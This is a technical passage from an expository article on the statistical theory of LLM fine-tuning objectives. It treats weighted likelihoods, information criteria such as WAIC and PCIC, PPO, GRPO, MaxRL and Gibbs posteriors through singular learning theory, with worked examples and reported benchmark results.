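With one parameter, we can restore the equality by multiplying both weights by 2/3, which makes the variance and the curvature both 0.25. But suppose a second prompt, with its own parameter, has two responses of weight 1. Its variance and curvature are already equal, so no single factor gives equality for both prompts.

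In a singular model the curvature can be zero in some directions, but we can still divide the mean square of the excess loss by its mean. Near the optimum, this ratio tends to 2 for a realisable likelihood, as it did in the a×b model, and to 3 in the 3-to-1 example.

The leading terms of the free energy do not depend on this ratio. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, extend Watanabe's proof to weighted posteriors and find that the integral still scales as n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Only the bounded remainder changes. In the 3-to-1 example, the part of the remainder that comes from fitting noise averages −0.75 instead of −0.5.

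The width of the posterior does depend on the mismatch. With n responses, the weighted posterior for u has a variance of about 2.67/n, the same as 2n draws from the 75 per cent source would give. But the best-fitting u varies from sample to sample with a variance of 4/n, equivalent to about 1.33n such draws. A nominal 95 per cent interval from the posterior therefore contains the true optimum only about 89 per cent of the time.

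### Prediction error and WAIC

In a realisable model, Watanabe's theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. This formula relies on the equality. The formula gives 0.5/n in the 3-to-1 example, but the weighted loss on new responses exceeds its minimum by 0.75/n.

When λ is unknown, statisticians often use Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates the loss on new data from the training data alone. WAIC adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the posterior variance of log p(y_i|x_i,w) averaged over the observations. For an ordinary likelihood, this works even when the model does not contain the source, provided relatively finite variance holds, because the noise is measured rather than assumed. But WAIC assumes that the same unweighted log-likelihood is used to train and score the model.

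Iba and Yano's replacement, the posterior covariance information criterion (PCIC), allows the two to differ. When the weights enter both, it is

PCIC = −(1/n) Σ s_i log(posterior mean of p(y_i|x_i,w)) + (1/n) Σ s_i² (posterior variance of log p(y_i|x_i,w)).

With every weight equal to 1, this is WAIC. The penalty squares each weight, as the gradient variance does. In the 3-to-1 example, the true gap between the weighted losses on new and training data is 1.5/n. The penalty is 0.83/n without weights, 1/n with unsquared weights, and 1.5/n with squared weights.

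The proof requires relatively finite variance, the same best parameters for training and scoring, and weights that stay between two positive constants. We must therefore remove responses with weight zero before counting n. Iba and Yano's weights depend on inputs, as when test prompts differ from training prompts. A reward depends on the response instead, but the same penalty is still correct in the 3-to-1 example. *Posterior covariance information criterion for general loss functions* (2022) extends the criterion beyond log-likelihoods.

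Iba and Yano tested PCIC on a small singular model, a single ReLU unit fitted to 50 noisy points. The test inputs were concentrated in a narrower range than the training inputs, and they used PCIC and WAIC separately to choose how strongly to weight the training points. The average test error with PCIC was very close to the best available, and closer than with WAIC.

For a fine-tuned policy, PCIC would estimate how well the policy fits the reweighted source, not the reward it earns.

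### Negative weights

Rewards are often +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so using them directly as weights gives wrong answers a negative weight. If the weights in the example are 3 and −1, the reweighted source would have to give A a probability of 1.5 and B a probability of −0.5. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is no longer a cross-entropy. Its expected value, −1.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p), falls without limit as p approaches 1. With a standard normal prior on u and 1,000 responses, the posterior would centre near u = 500 and move further out as more data arrived.

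Rewards affect the population loss only through each response's mean weight. If a checker marks the same response right 70 per cent of the time, rewards of +1 and −1 give it a mean weight of 0.4, which is positive and so doesn't make the loss unbounded below. But long responses rarely occur twice in a data set, so one response marked wrong is usually enough to leave the training loss with no lower bound.

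Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 16 sampled solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems. With weights of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, accuracy first rose and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs contained no answer in the required form. Subtracting a baseline of −1 from the rewards changes the weights to 2 and 0, which is equivalent to filtering out the wrong answers. Filtering was stable, but its final accuracy was well below that of their own method, which multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1. The weight of a wrong answer then shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, which keeps the objective bounded. But this factor changes with the policy, so no fixed reweighted source exists.

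Training on wrong answers did not help as clearly in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, who sampled new responses in every round. On three maths benchmarks, filtering out wrong answers averaged 52.3 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 25.9 per cent with LLaMA-3.2-3B. A method that also used wrong answers, with a reward of −1, averaged higher with Qwen (53.9 per cent) but lower with LLaMA (24.2 per cent).

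A likelihood can use wrong answers without negative weights. Suppose that a known share ρ of the source's responses to a prompt are right, and let π model the distribution of the right ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular response y is right:

P(right | x, y) = ρ π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

As long as the policy keeps this ratio at or below one, the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" sum to one, and the negative log probability of the observed label is an exact conditional NLL. If the policy can match the distribution of right answers, the optimum is the same as for filtering, and the wrong answers add information about that optimum. NVIDIA's negative-aware fine-tuning uses this decomposition and did significantly better than filtering on maths problems, although it also collects new responses during training.

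### A bound on the expected reward

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the expected reward J, the average of R(y) over responses drawn from π. Qin and Springenberg explain how filtering relates to this aim, using an inequality long known in robotics. First write J as an average over the data source:

J = average over μ of (π(y)/μ(y)) R(y).

Since z ≥ 1 + log z for every positive z, replacing the ratio π/μ with 1 + log(π/μ) gives a lower bound on J when the rewards are not negative. Only the average of R(y) log π(y) in this bound depends on the policy. If R is 0 or 1, that average is the log-likelihood of the kept responses, up to a constant factor, so filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on J.

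The bound is exact when the policy equals the source. The gradients also agree there, up to a factor equal to the share of responses kept, as *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) also shows. The bound loosens as training moves the policy away from the source.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the loss with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always does, and the data contain equally many pulls of each. Successful right pulls outnumber successful left pulls two to one, so filtered training produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time. This raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.83, while the bound rises only to 0.79. Always pulling right would give an expected reward of 1, but the bound there is minus infinity, because that policy gives probability zero to the successful left pulls in the data. The filtered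 loss is an exact likelihood with λ = 1/2, but the policy that minimizes it does not have the highest expected reward.

Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies each kept response's log-likelihood by q(y)/μ(y), where q is a delayed copy of the policy. While q is fixed, the objective is a weighted likelihood of the kind above. In the lever example, if training converges before each update of q, every update doubles the odds of pulling right, and the policy approaches the optimum. But each update changes the loss, so the whole run has no single λ.

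If q follows the policy exactly and the gradient treats it as a constant, the result is the gradient of −J. Like the −p loss behind dynamic fine-tuning, −J is linear in the response's probability, so it fails the normalisation test. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) analyses dynamic fine-tuning as a form of reward-weighted regression and finds it unstable on some tasks.

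Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Forced thinking" means that the evaluators inserted the word "Wait" to make the model continue reasoning.

| Training | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
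| Ordinary, with forced thinking | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per response | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. The experiment also departs from the derivation. Qin and Springenberg could not compute the probabilities of the Gemini model that wrote the traces, so they used the starting Qwen model in place of μ. The weights therefore measured how far training had moved the policy from that model, and the bound on J does not strictly apply.

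In simulated robot control, the rewards were known for every trajectory. On a walking task with mixed-quality data, filtering scored 58.8, repeating the better trajectories raised the score to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. On data from expert policies, the three methods scored about the same, and on several tasks established reinforcement-learning methods for fixed data scored higher than all three. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared iw-SFT with its own method, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and found that the two trained similarly but its own method ended with better results.

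## PPO, GRPO and other policy-gradient objectives

Unlike reward weighting, which uses a fixed set of responses, reinforcement learning samples new responses from the policy as it trains and makes the better ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are the best-known methods of this kind for language models. Their code minimises a loss that looks like a weighted log-likelihood, but this loss is used only to produce a gradient, which is correct only at the current weights.

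### A loss that is right at one point

For a single prompt, let R(y) be the reward for response y. The expected reward is J(w) = Σ_y π(y|w) R(y). The derivative of π is π times the derivative of log π, so

∇J(w) = Σ_y π(y|w) R(y) ∇log π(y|w).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling, even if R is a program with no derivative. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. The probabilities sum to one for every w, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward does not change ∇J. A baseline near the mean reward makes the estimate less noisy. We call A = R − b the advantage.

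Software for automatic differentiation needs a loss to differentiate. The code samples N responses at the current weights w_old, treats their advantages as constants, and minimises

−(1/N) Σ A_i log π(y_i|w).

At w = w_old, the expected gradient of this loss is −∇J. Suppose a prompt has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0. Let p be the probability of the right answer and u its log-odds, with p = 1/2 when the code draws its samples. The true objective is J = p. With no baseline, the expected loss is −½ log p. With a baseline of 1/2, the advantages are 1/2 and −1/2, and the expected loss is −u/4. At p = 1/2, the functions −p, −½ log p and −u/4 all have slope −0.25 in u. The loss without a baseline is a negative log-likelihood of the right answers alone, as in filtering. Adding the baseline, which is meant only to reduce noise, makes the loss linear in u with no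 lower bound, so it is no longer a negative log-likelihood.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one form, as an average of ∇log π times a coefficient. This form is useful for comparing updates, but it does not show which of the methods minimise a negative log-likelihood. The learning coefficient λ depends on the shape of a loss around its minimum, which the gradient at one point does not determine.

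### PPO's ratio and clipping

Sampling is expensive, so one would like to take several steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the loss above has no good justification and often changes the policy destructively. They replace log π with the ratio

ρ = π(y|w)/π(y|w_old).

If ρ is the ratio for a whole response and the old policy can produce every response, the average of ρA over samples from the old policy is J(w) − b for every w, so the ratio corrects the expected loss everywhere. But PPO uses a separate ratio for each token and does not correct for the earlier tokens being sampled from the old policy, so it is again exact only to first order around w_old.

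A large ratio can still push the policy too far on the evidence of a few samples. PPO therefore clips it:

loss = −min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip moves ρ to the nearer end of the interval if it lies outside, and ε is typically 0.2. For a positive advantage, the loss becomes flat once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. For a negative one, it becomes flat once ρ falls below 1 − ε. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without it. The best KL penalty they tried scored 0.74.

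In the example with two answers and a baseline of 1/2, the expected clipped loss is 1/2 − p up to p = 0.6 and −0.1 beyond it. Every policy with p between 0.6 and 1 is optimal, so λ = 0 inside that region, as for the hinge loss with unanimous labels. If an update moves the policy to p = 0.6, and new samples are then drawn with the baseline reset to 0.6, the flat region begins at 0.72. The coefficient of such a loss depends more on the clipping rule and the position of the old policy than on the task. The loss also has a corner where each flat region begins, so it is not analytic.

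The loss would fail the normalisation test even without clipping. Below p = 0.6, raising p lowers the loss on both answers, because the right answer has a positive advantage and the wrong one a negative advantage. Both values of exp(−loss) therefore rise, so no positive weights can keep their weighted sum constant, as a likelihood requires.

### GRPO's group-normalised advantage

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value head. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of G responses to each prompt from the old policy and sets

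A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and otherwise uses PPO's clipped loss plus a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and a penalty coefficient of 0.04, and its 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark.

In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, so the loss is not a sum over independent responses. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If two are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. The smallest independent unit is a prompt with its whole group of answers, so 1,000 prompts with 64 answers each would give a sample size n of at most 1,000.

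The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so every group that affects training contains negative ones. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy term of the loss is zero for every w. An LLC estimate from such groups is zero for any policy. As a policy learns to solve more of its training prompts, more of its groups contain only right answers, and the estimate could fall even if the geometry of J did not change.

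*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows recent practice and omits the division by the standard deviation. Each response's advantage still depends on the other responses' rewards through the group mean.

### Responses that the policy wrote itself

For online DPO, sampling from the current policy left an ordinary Bayesian posterior intact. Here the same calculation leaves nothing to learn from. Given the history, the probability of a recorded response and its reward is

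π(y|w_old) × (probability of the reward, given the prompt and response).

As in online DPO, the first factor does not depend on the hypothetical w. Here the second factor does not either, because a checker's verdict on a given answer does not depend on the policy. The likelihood is therefore constant in w, so the posterior equals the prior.

Treating the sampled responses as ordinary data with likelihood π(y|w) would put the minimum of the expected loss at w_old, because the distribution that best fits a policy's own samples is the policy itself. In a policy-gradient method, the update away from w_old comes entirely from the advantages, which no likelihood of the responses includes.

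One can also treat the prompts as the data and the sampled responses as a numerical tool for computing J. The objective is then a sum over prompts from a fixed source, which removes the problem of the moving source, but the exponential of the expected reward is still not the probability of an observation. Elliott and colleagues take a related approach, using a generalised posterior to obtain a free energy theorem for reinforcement learning.

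### Matching a reward-tilted policy

As in the derivation of DPO, the KL-regularised objective of RLHF equals

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where π* is the reference policy tilted towards high rewards, proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent short proof. Maximising the objective thus minimises the divergence from the policy to a fixed target. For a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.04, the tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^25, or about 70 billion.

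This resembles maximum likelihood, which also minimises a KL divergence to a fixed distribution. Averaged over responses from the target π*, the negative log-likelihood is KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant. The RLHF objective instead uses the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over responses from the policy and so involves no observed responses. If the prompts are treated as the data, the loss has one value for each prompt and each w. Then exp(−KL(π ‖ π*)) is a single number that changes with w, and there is no set of outcomes over which it could sum to a constant.

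If the policy class contains π* and the response probabilities stay above some positive bound, each divergence is at most a constant multiple of the other near the target. They therefore have the same volume law and the same λ. Otherwise, even their minima can differ. For example, three responses A, B and C might have target probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, while the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Fitting data from the target gives θ = 0, a uniform policy that produces the bad response C a third of the time. The reverse divergence has two equal minima, near θ = 3.5 and θ = −3.5, and each puts about 97 per cent of the probability on one of the two good responses.

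### Control as inference

A line of work known as control as inference does derive the KL-regularised objective from a likelihood. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews it. One introduces an imaginary yes/no variable O, "this response is optimal", and sets its probability given y to exp(R(y)/β), after shifting the rewards so that none is positive. If responses come from the reference policy, the probability of O = 1 is Z, the average of exp(R/β). For any policy π,

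log Z ≥ (average of R/β over π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*). The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by β. It is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood of O = 1, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains for language models.

But Z does not depend on w. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 0 and −1, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and β = 1. The log-likelihood of O = 1 is then −0.38 for every policy. Training raises the bound from −0.5 to −0.38 but does not change the likelihood. This is variational inference, in which the weights describe an approximation to the posterior over responses, whereas in Watanabe's theory the weights are the unknowns inferred from the data.

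O = 1 is also an assumption used in place of observed evidence. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) re-examines Levine's framework for inference over exponentiated rewards and proposes a modified version, which it presents as a principled treatment of the statistical problem of learning about an initially unknown system.

The likelihood can be made to depend on w by replacing the reference policy in the model with the policy. The probability that O = 1 is then the average of exp(R/β) over responses sampled from the policy. If right answers are "optimal" with probability one and wrong answers with probability zero, this average is the probability that the policy answers correctly.

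### Three functions of the pass rate

Let t be the pass rate, the total probability that the policy gives to correct responses to a prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards do gradient ascent on the average of h(t) over prompts, and differ only in the increasing function h.

REINFORCE with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise does gradient ascent on the pass rate t. If sampling continues until a fixed number of correct answers have appeared, the average of ∇log π over those answers alone has expectation ∇t/t, the gradient of log t. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(t(1 − t)), so its expected gradient at w_old is ∇t/√(t(1 − t)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √t. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result and notes that the derivation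 uses the exact mean and standard deviation, which a finite group only estimates.

A prompt's weight depends on the slope of h. The last two columns come from Davis and Recht's finite-sample formulas, applied to 16 responses per prompt. For rejection sampling, this means averaging over the correct responses among the 16 and skipping the prompt if none are correct.

| Method | h(t) | Slope at t = 0.01 | Slope at t = 0.5 | At 0.01, 16 samples | At 0.5, 16 samples |
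|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √t | 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Rejection sampling | log t | 100 | 2 | 14.9 | 2.0 |

In the limit, the logarithm gives the hard prompt 50 times the weight of the even one, and GRPO gives it 5 times. With 16 samples, these ratios shrink to about 7 and 2, because most groups for the hard prompt contain no correct answer. The slope multiplies ∇t, which is small for a hard prompt. If u is the log-odds of a correct answer, the derivative of t with respect to u is t(1 − t), so REINFORCE's gradient with respect to u is about 25 times smaller at t = 0.01 than at t = 0.5. The logarithm's gradient is about twice as large at t = 0.01 as at t = 0.5. GRPO's slope rises again as t approaches 1, reaching 10 at t = 0.99, so GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy has almost solved.

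According to Davis and Recht, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds of t. They also give a method for approximating any smooth h. Without the division, as in recent versions of GRPO, the result is t again, apart from effects of averaging over tokens.

Within each round, rejection sampling is a form of filtering, so cross-entropy on the correct responses is their exact NLL. This loss and −log t have the same expected gradient at w_old. Their gradients can differ elsewhere, because the round's NLL also penalizes changes to the proportions in which the policy at w_old produced the different correct responses, while −log t does not depend on those proportions. Refreshing the samples seems to help enough to justify giving up a fixed source. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* found that rejection sampling from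 the current policy matched sampling from the frozen starting model early on and clearly beat it later. GRPO did better than both.

### Is log t a likelihood?

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that the principled objective is log t, where t is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, and that people use expected reward only because they cannot differentiate through sampling. In their account, the model writes hidden reasoning z and then an answer f(z), and each prompt provides a single binary observation, whether the answer is correct. Maximum likelihood therefore maximises the average of log t, just as cross-entropy training does for a classifier. They describe the expected reward as a first-order approximation to this likelihood, since log t = −Σ_k (1 − t)^k/k.

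Davis and Recht disagree, arguing that log t can be naturally read as maximum likelihood only if each question has a single correct answer. If there are several, it resembles a classification problem in which many labels count as correct. They see no reason to prefer any h to t itself. If the policy is expressive enough, every increasing h has the same optimum, a policy that always answers correctly. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between log loss and hinge loss.

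For questions with an answer key, such as most maths benchmarks, Tajwar and colleagues are right. The recorded outcome is the key's answer y*, and t is the probability that the model gives to y* after summing over all the reasoning that leads to it. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. The key exists before training, so the source is fixed, and n is the number of questions. The responses sampled during training only help to estimate the sum over hidden reasoning, which is too large to compute exactly, so they are not data. The one difficulty, which also arises in supervised fine-tuning, is that the minimum lies at infinite logits when the key is never ambiguous.

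Davis and Recht's objection holds when there are many correct responses, as with programs or proofs. The probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" still sum to one, but it is unclear where the observation "correct" comes from. If we recorded the checker's verdicts on the policy's responses and treated them as draws from a model with pass rate t, the expected NLL would be lowest at the policy's current pass rate, so training would not change the policy. The objective is log t only if we assume that every recorded verdict is "correct", which is the same kind of assumption as O = 1.

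On such data, the normalisation test cannot rule out any increasing h(t) that is finite at t = 1. Since "incorrect" never occurs, one can set the probability of "correct" to exp(h(t) − h(1)) and give the remainder to "incorrect". This works for t and the arcsine as well as for log t, and each resulting model contains a source that is always correct. The logarithm differs only in that its probability of "correct" is the policy's real pass rate. An answer key avoids this problem because an answer that is wrong for one question is the recorded answer to another, so the data can contradict the model's predictions.

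The choice of h matters for singular learning theory, even where Davis and Recht call it superfluous. On a single prompt, all three functions have their optimum at t = 1. Near t = 1, −log t and 1 − t are almost equal and have the same λ. The excess loss for the arcsine is about 2√(1 − t), so it is below ε only when 1 − t is below about ε²/4, which makes its λ twice as large. The hinge and logistic losses differed in the same way.

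The choice of objective also changes the optimum when raising t on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose the policy cannot distinguish two kinds of question, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". The averages of t and arcsin √t are then highest when the policy always gives the more common answer, as with the −p loss in supervised fine-tuning. The average of log t is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as it appears in the answer key.

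### MaxRL

Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), the method of Tajwar and colleagues, follows from the series for log t. The term (1 − t)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail, so the gradient of log t is the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Keeping only the first T terms gives a family of objectives that starts at t for T = 1 and approaches log t as T grows.

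For N sampled responses of which K are correct, the MaxRL estimator sums ∇log π over the correct ones and divides by K, or returns zero if K = 0. Its average given at least one success is ∇log t. At least one success occurs with probability 1 − (1 − t)^N, so the estimator's overall average is (1 − (1 − t)^N)∇log t, which is the gradient of the objective with T = N. REINFORCE divides by N instead, so extra samples only make its estimate less noisy, while in MaxRL they also change the objective.

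The version used in practice subtracts the average of ∇log π over all N responses, which gives an advantage of (r_i − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. Its code differs from GRPO's mainly in dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. The revised text of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this version has T = N − 1, because it also skips prompts with no successful response. With 16 samples, the loss on a prompt with t = 0 is then capped at 3.3, while −log t would be infinite. *RL2ML* (2026) introduces other objectives between t and log t whose estimators also exactly match a finite-sample objective.

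Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on a task where the exact likelihood is available. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for the right class. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training. This confirms the mathematics in a case where log t is clearly a likelihood.

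They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. RLOO (REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other attempts as the baseline) did worse with 128 attempts than MaxRL did with 4. GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a fixed set of school maths problems, a 360-million-parameter model reached its peak accuracy after about 10 passes under GRPO and RLOO. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

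The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 1,000 steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, it also improved pass@k over both the GRPO model and the model before training, whereas GRPO often lowered pass@k for large k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same coverage.

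These results strongly support giving more weight to hard prompts, but they are weaker evidence for the likelihood interpretation. Many of the mazes have several valid paths, so MaxRL also does well where log t can't naturally be read as a likelihood of data. With 16 samples, its weight on a prompt with t = 0.01 is 14, far below the 100 given by the derivative of log t. Another function with a similar slope might work as well.

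### Rewards between right and wrong

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Its objective is the average of log P(R > τ) over all thresholds τ, where a reward R above τ counts as a pass. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is log t again.

They justify the objective with an imagined audit. The policy writes L independent responses, each with its own threshold, and passes only if every response exceeds its threshold. The log-probability of passing, divided by L, approaches the objective as L grows. Because of that division, exp(−loss) is the L-th root of a probability. The objective matches a likelihood more closely if we instead draw one random threshold per prompt and record "passed", though nobody observed this record either. The objective is then the log-likelihood of that record, averaged over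 the thresholds, just as label smoothing is an averaged likelihood for altered data.

The method helps most when good responses are rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that it learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01 per cent, where methods based on expected reward failed. When the task was to make programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program, while the best of 1,024 samples from a model trained with the method ran 7.7 times as fast.

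## What holds for losses that are not likelihoods

Hinge losses, KTO, reward-weighted likelihoods and policy-gradient objectives fail the normalisation test, so each gives a Gibbs posterior but not an ordinary Bayesian one. Two results from 2026 recover parts of Watanabe's theory for Gibbs posteriors. Wang and Yang bound the average loss under a Gibbs posterior for finite samples, and Elliott and colleagues prove a free energy formula for reinforcement learning.

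### The Gibbs posterior

For a loss with sample average L_n(w) and a prior φ(w), the Gibbs posterior is

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−ωn L_n(w)),

where ω is a positive constant, known as the learning rate or inverse temperature. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and ω = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior. For other losses, the exponential is only a weight that favours parameters with low loss.

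One can reach the same distribution without mentioning probabilities of data. Among all distributions ρ over parameters, the Gibbs posterior minimises

(average of L_n(w) over ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ φ)/(ωn).

The second term is a charge for moving away from the prior, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

In 2016, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker argued that the weight has to be exponential, and Elliott and colleagues use this argument to justify a posterior for reinforcement learning. The main requirement is coherence: updating on one batch of data and then on another should give the same result as a single update on the summed losses. If an update multiplies the prior density by a continuous function h of the loss and then rescales, coherence requires h(l₁)h(l₂) to be proportional to h(l₁ + l₂), and only exponentials have this property. The weight 1/(1 + l), for example, also favours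 low loss but is not coherent. A parameter with losses of 0 and 0 gets a weight of 1 either way, while one with losses of 1 and 1 gets 1/4 in two steps and 1/3 in one.

### Choosing the temperature

Coherence does not determine ω, since the weight exp(−2l) is just as coherent as exp(−l). Elliott and colleagues nonetheless take the coherence argument to single out ω = 1. For a likelihood, normalisation fixes ω = 1, because the probabilities of the outcomes sum to one and their squares generally do not. If a loss fails the test at every scale, ω has no such natural value.

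The choice of ω affects which parameters the posterior concentrates on at a given sample size. In the earlier example of two regions, the posterior switched from the simpler region to the more accurate one at about n = 9,100. Under a Gibbs posterior, it switches when ωn is about 9,100, so at about n = 910 for ω = 10 and n = 91,000 for ω = 0.1. Apart from sampling noise, ω changes when the posterior moves between regions but not the order in which it does so. The scale of the reward has the same effect in reinforcement learning, since giving ten points instead of one for a right answer is equivalent to raising ω tenfold.

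We can choose ω to match noise to curvature, but different prompts can need different factors, as the reward-weighted example showed. At the V-shaped minimum of the hinge loss, the mean square of the excess loss goes to zero faster than its mean, so no finite ω makes the two match.

### A bound for finite samples

Wang and Yang restrict ω to a range instead of fixing it. Let f be the excess loss on one example and K(w) its mean. Their Bernstein-type condition requires constants C and b such that, for every w,

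mean of exp(t(f − K)) ≤ exp(t²CK/2) whenever |t| ≤ 1/(2b).

For small t, this condition implies that the variance of f is at most C times its mean, which is essentially relatively finite variance. If the loss is bounded, Bernstein's inequality gives the converse, with different constants. So the earlier arguments for relatively finite variance also establish this condition when the loss is bounded.

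If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, and ω is below both 2/C and 1/(2b), then with probability at least 1 − δ

average of K over the posterior ≤ 2/((1 − ωC/2)ωn) × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + c₀],

where c₀ does not depend on n. The bound is thus of order λ log n / n.

The proof uses the condition twice. It first bounds the posterior's average population loss by the sample loss under any comparison distribution ρ, plus a term for the divergence of ρ from the prior. It then replaces that sample loss with the population loss. With the best choice of ρ, the bound reduces to minus the log of an integral of φ exp(−cnK), where c is a constant. This integral does not depend on the data, and by the volume law it contributes λ log n. The argument does not need exp(−loss) to sum to one, and it needs an analytic loss only to the extent that the volume law does.

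The bound also applies to the V-shaped hinge example, with λ = 1, even though that loss is neither analytic nor a likelihood. The example has a single score s, 75 per cent agreement and a flat prior on scores from −1 to 3. The condition holds with C = 6 and 1/(2b) = 1/2, so ω can be anything below 1/3. With ω = 1/6, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is loose, at 0.19 compared with an actual average excess loss of about 0.006.

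Wang and Yang verify the condition for only two losses, squared error and the logistic loss, both of which are already likelihoods. Even for these losses, the permitted range of ω is narrow. For squared error they obtain C = 32B² + 4σ², where B bounds the size of the predictions and σ² measures the noise. If ratings from 1 to 5 are centred so that predictions lie between −2 and 2, and σ² is 4, then C is 144 and ω must be below 1/72. That corresponds to a normal model with a standard deviation above 6, which is wider than the rating scale.

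For the logistic loss, they assume bounded scores and label probabilities between τ and 1 − τ. The constant is then 8/(τ(1 − τ)), so ω must be below τ(1 − τ)/4, which is at most 1/16. With these constants, the theorem does not cover the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which has ω = 1. Their lemma also proves the condition only near the best predictor, but the theorem uses it everywhere. When the scores are bounded, the convexity argument given earlier for Bradley–Terry losses proves the condition everywhere.

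The theorem also applies to regression with ReLU networks, whose outputs are not differentiable everywhere. If such a network can compute the true function, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes it, however large the trained network is.

When the variance condition fails, a weaker bound that David McAllester proved in 1999 still holds for any loss between 0 and 1. It limits the gap between sample loss and population loss, but the limit shrinks only as 1/√n.

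### A free energy formula for reinforcement learning

Wang and Yang's theorem needs a fixed source of data, which a policy in training does not have. Elliott and colleagues work with the regret G(w), the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy with weights w. For a language model, let V*(x) be the best expected reward that any policy can get on prompt x, and let g(y) = V*(x) − R(y) be the shortfall of a single response. If response y_i came from a policy with weights w_i, their estimate of the regret is

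G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [π(y_i|w)/π(y_i|w_i)] g(y_i).

Like the whole-response ratio discussed under PPO, this ratio makes the estimate correct on average for every w. In a general environment the ratio also contains the environment's transition probabilities, but these cancel. We can therefore use a Gibbs posterior built on G_n to compare policies that never generated any data.

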